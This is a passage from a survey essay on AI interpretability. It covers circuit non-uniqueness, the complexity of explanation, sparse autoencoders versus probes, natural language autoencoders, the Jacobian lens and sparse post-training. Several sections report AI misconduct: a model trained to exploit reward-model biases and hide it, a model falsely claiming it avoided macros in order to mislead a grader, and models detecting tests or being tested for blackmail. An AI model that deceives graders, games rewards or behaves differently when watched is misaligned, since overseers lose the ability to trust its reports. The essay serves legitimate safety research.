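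Restricting the search to linear maps also assumes that the network represents variables linearly. If it represents a variable non-linearly, a linear search can miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network does not use it. This makes the result for the third layer of the comparison network hard to interpret, because the variable may have been there in a non-linear form, or the non-linear map may have constructed it. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear representations of some concepts, so researchers cannot take the linear assumption for granted.

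A theory of how networks learn could supply a justification. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study mathematically how training produces linear representations. Researchers could also restrict the variables instead of the map. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction* proposes testing structures that linguists already have reason to believe in, such as rules about how sounds change. This would reduce the number of arbitrary hypotheses, but a language model may have learned something that no linguist has described.

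### The cost of finding an explanation

Even a unique explanation might be too hard to compute. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the work needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No known method solves NP-complete problems this fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this distinction to compare models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "fast" means tractable. The other entries name classes of problems that nobody can solve quickly in every case, and experts believe $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P are harder than NP.

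| Question about the model | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that alters the output? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of inputs enough to fix the output? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest such set? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

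Neural networks are hard to explain by this standard because they can compute any logical formula. A method that quickly answered these questions for every network would also quickly solve any logical puzzle that can be encoded in a network. Checking directly whether some inputs fix the output while 50 other binary inputs vary would mean trying $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion.

The search for circuits has a similar problem. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form $2^{144}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many versions of the search are intractable for MLPs, including some that ask only for an approximate answer. They also found more modest questions that are tractable.

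These results concern the worst case. If the standard beliefs about these classes are right, no method is fast for every network. The hard cases include networks built to encode a difficult puzzle, which training may rarely produce. Barceló and colleagues call for an analysis that depends less on the worst case and more on the properties that make real models hard to interpret.

Researchers also don't need the smallest circuit to learn something. Wang and colleagues found the 26 heads by working backwards from the output, without trying every set. In the network with the two switches, we can start with all four units and remove one at a time, as long as the answers stay correct. Removing O and then B leaves F and S, while removing F and then S leaves O and B. Both searches take only a few steps and end when we can't remove anything more. But the order of removal determines which circuit we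 find, so after one fast search we may not know that the other exists.

A search can also come with a guarantee for the particular network it examines, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to provide. The hardness results don't rule this out, but they imply that any fast method for finding the smallest circuit will fail on some networks. Ordinary language models may or may not be among them. The success with GPT-2 small is weak evidence because nobody has shown that the circuit found there is the smallest.

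### Explanations as hypotheses

One reply to the problem of several explanations is to accept them all. Some differ only in detail, as when one abstract procedure covers two algorithms for modular addition that are more specific. In the network with four units, O and B are enough to produce the right answers, and so are F and S. Both findings are true, but it would be a mistake to report either as the whole mechanism.

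*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this reply into a statistical method. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result by giving the language model BERT random weights. A simple probe could predict better than chance whether film-review sentences were positive or negative.

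They propose that researchers treat an explanation $e$ as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network. Researchers should state which explanations they allow, how they measure errors and which questions they will ask. If $q$ is a question, $D$ the measure of error and $\mu$ the distribution from which they draw the questions, the explanation's average error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\bigr].$$

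The explanation is identifiable if exactly one allowed candidate has the lowest error. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. If even the best candidate has a high error, the class of allowed explanations is wrong for this network.

This also helps decide what to do about the ambiguity. If many candidates fit because they are too flexible, like Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps, the remedy is to restrict the candidates. We need to ask more questions when the network really contains several sufficient routes, as we did by exchanging the values of O and B. If some candidate is correct on every question, asking fewer never helps, because dropping a question can only let more candidates through.

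Researchers should also repeat the analysis on copies of the network with random weights. With 20 such copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. The unrestricted alignment maps would fail this test, because a trained network cannot score higher than a random one that already scores 100%. Passing would show that the method had detected something that training produced, but other explanations might pass as well.

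Someone who believes that each network carries out one particular algorithm can accept all this, but they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm, and simplicity will not always provide it. A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues are sympathetic to this view, but they warn that a test of usefulness can also give impressive results by chance unless it has a proper control.

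Prediction and control can require different explanations. Either pair of units predicts the network's answer for every position of the switches, but running the network also gives those answers. Someone who wanted to stop the network from ever outputting "yes" might read the account based on O and B and disable those units, which would change nothing. The ambiguity would cause this mistake because nobody had tested disabling them. Choosing the wrong explanation does no practical harm if both predict the same result for every intervention anyone will ever make, but it can do harm if they match on every test and differ in a situation that arises later.

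### Limits that readable models share

The network with the switches is readable by design, since every unit has a name and a known function. Its behaviour still has two circuits of the same size, so non-uniqueness does not depend on how a model was made. Even for the spam filter that checks for two suspicious words, there are two equally short reasons why it blocks a message containing both.

The results on complexity apply to readable models too. Finding the smallest set of inputs that fixes the output is NP-complete for decision trees, so a doctor who can follow a large tree may still have no fast way to find the shortest reason for a diagnosis. Counting the ways to complete a partial input that produce a given output is hard for linear models, though a fast method can approximate the count as closely as we like. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks.

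Sutter and colleagues' result is easier to avoid through model design, because their theorem depends on searching for a map between the activations and the algorithm's variables. If a model computes its output from variables its designers fixed in advance, as Guide Labs' model does, nobody has to search for a map to locate them. But the theorem would still apply to a search inside the opaque network that computes those variables.

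## Has looking inside trained models solved practical problems?

An explanation that is neither complete nor unique may still help someone find a fault. Practical results are easier to judge than explanations, because people can check whether a tool caught a harmful request without knowing what the network truly contains. But a fair test has to compare the tool with simpler ways to get the same result, such as searching the training data or changing the prompt.

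### A model with a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a language model and asked teams of researchers to find it, without telling them what it was or how the model had acquired it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) later reused this auditing game and describes the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. To win, an auditor had to discover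 that the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

Three of the four teams could study the model's weights and activations and search its training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. The game did not show how much looking inside the model had helped, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights and activations.

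Later experiments, in which AI agents did the auditing, suggest that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that did not. The autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Agents that could run an ordinary search on only the pretraining text often found the documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they spent most of their effort on that data.

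A developer can usually search its own training data, so this is a useful way to audit a model. But the training data may not include documents that describe a real fault, and then an auditor would need a tool that does more than lead back to the data.

### Plain probes against sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with plain linear probes in Gemma 2 9B on detecting harmful requests, a task with a clear measure of success. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, texts designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

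The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training. Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do well on this test because a probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that can use every number in the activation.

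The plain probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new prompts, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 99.9% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. A combination of about 20 latents fitted them well but did clearly worse than the plain probe on the new ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

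The autoencoder did help the researchers find a fault in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the plain probe's success.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets. They tested four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, probes on latents did worse than logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear probe, in all four. Probes on latents did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods and choosing the most promising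 method for each dataset brought no consistent gain.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found latents that revealed problems in datasets, then got similar results without an autoencoder, in one case simply by looking at the ordinary texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough method to compare against. Earlier successes deserve some caution for the same reason. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* mentions cases in which latents helped remove bias from a classifier or stop a model from writing a certain kind of code, but each examined a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour.

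AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests methods for steering models and detecting concepts. On two Gemma 2 models, asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt steered better than any method that changed activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the difference between average activations on relevant and unrelated texts. This method had worked poorly for Templeton and colleagues when they used only a handful of examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

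The detection results count against sparse autoencoders but in favour of other post-hoc methods. Nobody trained Gemma to make harmful intent easy to detect inside the model, yet a linear probe could detect it almost perfectly after training. The steering result is worse for post-hoc methods in general, because the method that performed best did not require looking inside the model.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the autoencoder's failure. The dictionary may have missed the relevant directions or learned them badly. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would describe it poorly using only a few. They say no single negative result is decisive, but that compelling successes should be easier to find if the method is a big step forward. DeepMind's team therefore lowered the priority of research on sparse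 autoencoders but kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. Probes are less suited to that because someone has to choose which property to look for first.

Detecting a problem does not fix it, either. Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that post-hoc tools explain behaviour but cannot correct it systematically. Yang cites a study by Basu and colleagues in which steering did not reliably close a large gap between what a model represented internally and what it output. Yang also argues that post-hoc explanations arrive only after the output, too late to prevent harm, but some probes can be used earlier. In DeepMind's experiment, reading the activations at the end of the user's message worked about as well as the best alternative, so a system could block a request before the model began its reply.

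### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder was an attempt to get descriptions of activations without choosing the properties in advance. It consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average of

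$$\|h - R(z)\|^2.$$

This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on Claude's summaries of texts. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

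To check for a private code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the descriptions often contained false claims, which did not become rarer with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

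Anyone can check such claims against the text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, so the researchers tested some of them by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, and Claude's next line ended in "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description to mention a mouse instead, with "house" as a rhyme. They reconstructed one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to Claude's own activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

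The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. Another experiment avoids this objection. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random direction. Neither word names a number, so the description seems to have captured something that influenced the choice. However, the setting was fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

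The team also returned to the auditing game, this time without giving the agents any training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in fewer than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the model's activations referred to known biases of reward models.

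The verbaliser's training text contained none of the invented documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the model trained on them. Some of what it wrote may therefore have come from its own weights rather than from the activation it was describing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out the model's latent knowledge. An auditor who wants to know what training put into the model can use such a clue whatever its source, but it is weaker evidence of why the model suggested chocolate on this occasion.

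The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions of a later layer often named particular biases but did not connect them with reward models, and winning required discovering that connection.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, puts activations into words without a second language model. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect the words that the model writes at that point or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position $t'$, the lens computes the average

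$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_{\ell}$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output.

The average matters because a single prompt might use a concept in a way specific to that prompt. Suppose a direction for France makes "Paris" more likely in questions about capitals, "euro" more likely in questions about currencies, and "France" somewhat more likely in many contexts. A calculation on one question about capitals might rank "Paris" first, while the average over many prompts might rank "France" first.

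The lens leaves less room for invention than a verbaliser, because it applies one fixed calculation to the activation and returns a list of tokens. But people still have to interpret the list. The lens returned "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. Someone who already knows the planted behaviour can more easily recognise these words as clues. The basic method also misses concepts that need more than one token, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

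The researchers checked the lens by removing the representations it identifies. Anthropic reports that Claude could still converse normally without them but lost its more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens returned words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Anthropic also published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists whose theory inspired the work. However, Anthropic ran the experiments itself, and outside commentary does not replicate them.

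### What developers found in their own models

The clearest practical success for natural language autoencoders involved a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one Russian case, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to cause the mistake, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

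This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, which support the explanation independently of the tool that suggested it. The tool may not have been necessary, though, since someone who had seen only the wrong answers might also have thought to search the data for mismatched languages.

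The researchers also investigated a case of possible deception. They gave Claude a calculator rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude used it but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of the activations referred to deception, but only when Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the simpler explanation that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied more on its own result than on the calculator's.

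Developers report some of this work in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell a case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader. Anyone who read the program could have seen the macro and the false line, so the activations mainly add evidence about the model's motive.

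Training produces too much to read in full, so Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders to decide what to read. According to *Section 4b*, part of an outside digest of the card, an automated system sampled transcripts from late in training and flagged those that activated certain latents unusually strongly. These latents had labels such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The system then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same digest, lists other labels, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

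The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats active latents for concealment and manipulation as a warning sign, along with cases in which earlier versions of the model acted without permission. The actions are better evidence than the latents' labels, because a latent called "guilt and shame" may respond to stories about guilt as well as to the model's own conduct. The label also does not show that the model feels anything. But a rough label can be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, since a person can then check what happened in them.

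Internal analysis may be most useful for finding out whether a model detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety evaluation and still cause harm in use. Anthropic reports signs that Claude was aware of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, where Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was below 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

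Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got these figures by taking 50 random tokens from each response and having a language model judge the description of each one. A single positive judgement was enough to count the whole response. The percentages therefore depend on the number of tokens. If the judge wrongly accepted one description in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would flag

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

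of responses in which the model was not aware of a test. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that errors of this kind do not explain the 26%.

Nobody can observe a model's awareness directly, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to seem more realistic. But in a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the measurement was lower than the rate at which Claude openly said it suspected a test, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant part of a long response. The researchers recommend using the figures to compare tests, not as the probability that the model believes it is being tested.

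### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Disappointing results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes. Researchers choose a task that they can measure today and that stands in for such a problem. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. The team still recommends curiosity-driven exploration, but with a time limit and a measurable task at the end to test what the researchers think they have learned.

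*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports this approach by citing Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Nanda has also become less hopeful about understanding models completely. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that models had turned out to be too messy for the robust guarantees some people want, though he thought the field had already achieved useful things. Robert Wiblin introduced the interview by calling the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead".

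One worry about the pragmatic approach is that researchers will pursue performance on a chosen task instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals takes substantial resources and has to compete with methods that don't require them. The projects that survive will therefore be those that perform best on the task, whether or not they produce any understanding. The essay calls natural language autoencoders a bad compromise, because researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to a description and the verbaliser may make up the reasoning it reports.

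Anthropic's results partly answer this criticism, because the mismatched training data was real and the agents did better at the auditing game. But the criticism is right that success on these tasks does not establish that the descriptions are faithful, since a description that is wrong about the computation can still help an investigator find the problem.

There is also a case for research without a measurable task. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, and that demanding results within ten years would have discouraged both men. This is a good reason to fund some research with unclear benefits, but it helps less in deciding which research to fund, since most such ideas do not turn out to be as useful as Newton's.

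In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has an interest in the outcome, says it wants tools that can trace a fault to its cause and repair it without side effects, as programmers do with ordinary software. Its example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI's expert testers noticed before the release that something felt "off", but they had no way to diagnose it. A probe for flattery would have helped only if someone had already identified flattery as the problem.

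Goodfire also argues that it is too early to give up. It estimates that fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, and notes that researchers have already found structure in trained models. For example, the activations of Evo 2, a genome model, reflect the evolutionary relationships between species. Trained networks can therefore contain structure that people recognise, but a complete account of them may still be out of reach.

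The two programmes are less separate than the argument implies. The investigation of the rigged calculator began with a quick, unreliable description and used an attribution graph, a product of research into mechanisms, to check it. If everyone had worked only on tasks that simple methods could already measure, that check might not have been available.

### Finding a fault and ruling faults out

An unreliable tool can still provide valuable leads, because people can check them by other means. When the tool finds nothing, there is no lead to check, so the result's value depends on how often the tool detects faults that exist.

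The auditing game gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, that an audit finds such an objective 15% of the time, and that it never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds something, the model certainly has the objective. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model has one is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 46\%.$$

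The clean result barely changes the probability. Ten independent audits that found nothing would lower it to about 16%, but ten audits with the same tool are not independent if they can all fail for the same reason. For example, an auditor who always read the later layer of the model in the game could have kept missing the connection with reward models.

Researchers could also measure the 15% only because they had planted the objective and could count the successes. For a fault that nobody has thought of, the detection rate is unknown and may be zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. If the model can't put the trigger into words, their method could miss it even though another method could detect it. Similarly, the probe for harmful intent did almost perfectly on two jailbreaks that were not in its training data,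 but its performance on jailbreaks invented later is unknown.

Audits also leave gaps because describing every token is expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, and audits often involve longer ones, so the auditor has to choose which parts to examine. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A developer can reduce that risk by planting many kinds of fault in test models and reporting how often its tools find each kind, and how much of the real model's output they examined.

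## Can a trained model be altered so that it is easier to explain?

Further training can make a finished model easier to explain, without the developer having to start again. An auditor whose tools miss too much can therefore either look for better tools or ask the developer to adapt the model to the existing ones. If post-hoc interpretability is defined by timing, adapting the model is no longer purely post-hoc, because the weights were changed to make it easier to explain. But if the altered model still reaches its answers the same way the original did, an explanation of one would also explain the other.

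### Closing attention connections

In an ordinary attention head, each position gives some weight to every earlier position, so information can take many routes through the network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds a switch to each of these connections. When position $i$ reads from position $j$, the head uses a list of numbers $q_i$ computed at $i$ and another list $k_j$ computed at $j$. The switch $A_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The head multiplies its usual attention weight by $A_{ij}$, so no information passes through the connection when the switch is 0. The rest of the formula stays the same, so training can start from an existing model's weights.

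The training then closes as many connections as it can without letting the model get worse at predicting text:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le \tau.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\tau$ for the highest loss allowed. In practice, training minimises the expected number of open connections plus $\lambda(L - \tau)$. The coefficient $\lambda$ grows when the loss rises above $\tau$, so that prediction takes priority, and shrinks when the loss falls below $\tau$, so that more connections close. Another term penalises differences between the new model's probabilities and the original's.

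Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small and to OLMo-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. They set the loss limits slightly above the original losses, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, and both models finished within 0.01 of those limits. On average, 0.22% of the connections in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo stayed open. For the 64-token texts used with GPT-2, that is fewer than ten connections per head. OLMo kept most of its performance on a range of benchmarks.

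To compare circuits, the researchers ranked the heads by how much patching each one changed the output, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. To continue a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across all the tasks, including sentences like the one about Mary and John, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative, because the training penalised connections directly. The exact ratios deserve some caution because Draye and colleagues froze the remaining parts either at zero or at an average value, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model.

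The sparse model also helps explain attention, which attribution graphs usually treat as fixed. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than forty heads in the original GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from latents for "large" to the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse model. With so few heads, the researchers could trace which latents directed the heads' attention, and found that latents for both "opposite" and "large" contributed. Computing an attribution graph also took minutes instead of hours.

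The MLPs, the weights inside each head and the residual stream stayed dense. The method therefore makes it easier to see where information moves, but the information itself may be as hard to interpret as before.

### The same loss from a different computation

Two models can have the same average loss and behave differently. Suppose the original model gives the correct next word a probability of 50% in each of two texts, while the altered model gives it 25% in one and 100% in the other. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, and it averages about 0.69 for both models. The penalty on differing probabilities discourages such differences, but it is also an average, and it constrains only the altered model's outputs.

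Draye and colleagues checked how much of GPT-2's original computation remained in the sparse version. On two tasks, 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse model were also among the most important in the original. They don't report the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many heads they compared. It would be about 42% for two random sets of 60 of GPT-2's 144 heads, and about 7% for two random sets of 10. For individual connections, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The original also directs much of its attention in the later layers to the first token of the text, while the sparse model directs almost none there.

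The researchers accept these differences. They say they wanted the training to reorganise the computation into something simpler, not to preserve the original model's circuits. The nine heads therefore explain how the sparse model copies letters, but provide at most a hypothesis about GPT-2 as OpenAI released it.

The alteration took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. That is a tiny fraction of the computing power developers use to train a 7-billion-weight model from scratch. Draye and colleagues leave open whether penalising connections from the start of training would produce simpler circuits. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs would expect it to, because they think such constraints work best while a network is still forming its representations.

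### A readable partner for an unchanged model

Researchers at OpenAI tried training a second, more readable model alongside the original, which they left unchanged. The second model, described in Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, is weight-sparse, meaning that nearly all its weights are zero and each neuron has only a few connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports understandable descriptions for up to 20–30% of the most important nonzero weights in such models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones. Because a sparse model trained by itself doesn't explain a dense one, Gao and colleagues connected the two with what they call bridges.

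There is a bridge before every attention part and every MLP. Its encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations $h_i^d$ into the sparse model's activations $h_i^s$, and its decoder $g_i$ translates them back. Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and the bridges have to meet two requirements:

- The translations must be accurate, so that $f_i(h_i^d) \approx h_i^s$ and $g_i(h_i^s) \approx h_i^d$.
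- The models must be interchangeable partway through. If the dense model runs up to point $i$ and the sparse model finishes the computation from the translated activations, the output should match that of the dense model alone. The same applies when the sparse model starts and the dense one finishes.

Each of these mixed runs switches between the two models only once. A four-layer network has eight attention and MLP parts, and each could come from either model, which gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, and regard the runs with one switch as a first approximation.

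They tested the idea on a four-layer dense model of Python code. In its sparse partner, they found a channel (one number in the residual stream) that records whether a string of text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. They took a double-quoted string and calculated how the channel would differ if the quotation mark were single. They then translated the difference into a change in the dense model's activations:

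$$\Delta h^d = s\,(a' - a)\,d.$$

Here $a$ is the channel's actual value, $a'$ its value for a single quotation mark, $d$ the direction that the decoder assigns to the channel, and $s$ a strength between 0 and 1. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. Another test used a different sparse partner and changed a channel that distinguishes lines of code ending in a colon. This made the dense model more likely to write a colon where it should have started a new line, but the effect was weaker.

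Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary, and each test concerns one channel that they chose by hand. In the tests, the translated directions influenced the dense model as predicted. But a good probe can also supply such a direction, so the tests don't establish that the dense model goes through the same steps as the sparse circuit. The decoder was also trained to produce activations from which the dense model could continue correctly.

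A more demanding test would change each step of the sparse circuit in turn, on new inputs, and check whether the dense model's later activations change as the bridges predict. This would test causal abstraction, with the bridges as the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can create a match by itself. The bridges are less flexible, because their decoders are linear and their encoders are linear except for a step that keeps only the largest values. Researchers could still repeat the procedure on a dense model with random weights as a control. If a bridged pair passed the test, this would show that a network not trained to be readable follows steps people can read, at least on the tested inputs.

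Even without a bridge that maps between their activations, a sparse model can provide evidence about a dense one by revealing surprising errors that both make. One sparse circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that it would make errors on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models might fail for another reason, but without the sparse circuit, researchers would have had little reason to look for this weakness.

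Bridges also require a lot of computing power, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain the most advanced models completely in this way. They suggest training a sparse partner only for a narrow set of inputs, such as those that might elicit deception or refusals.

### Adding concepts to a frozen network

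For image classifiers, a much cheaper alteration is to keep most of the network and replace its final step. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a list of concepts, such as visual patterns that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, and find a direction $c_i$ in the network's activations that separates the two groups. The concept's score for a new image $x$ is

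$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\|c_i\|^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation. A new linear classifier then computes the answer as a weighted sum of the scores, using as few concepts as it can. Its weights show which concepts count towards each answer, and an expert can edit them.

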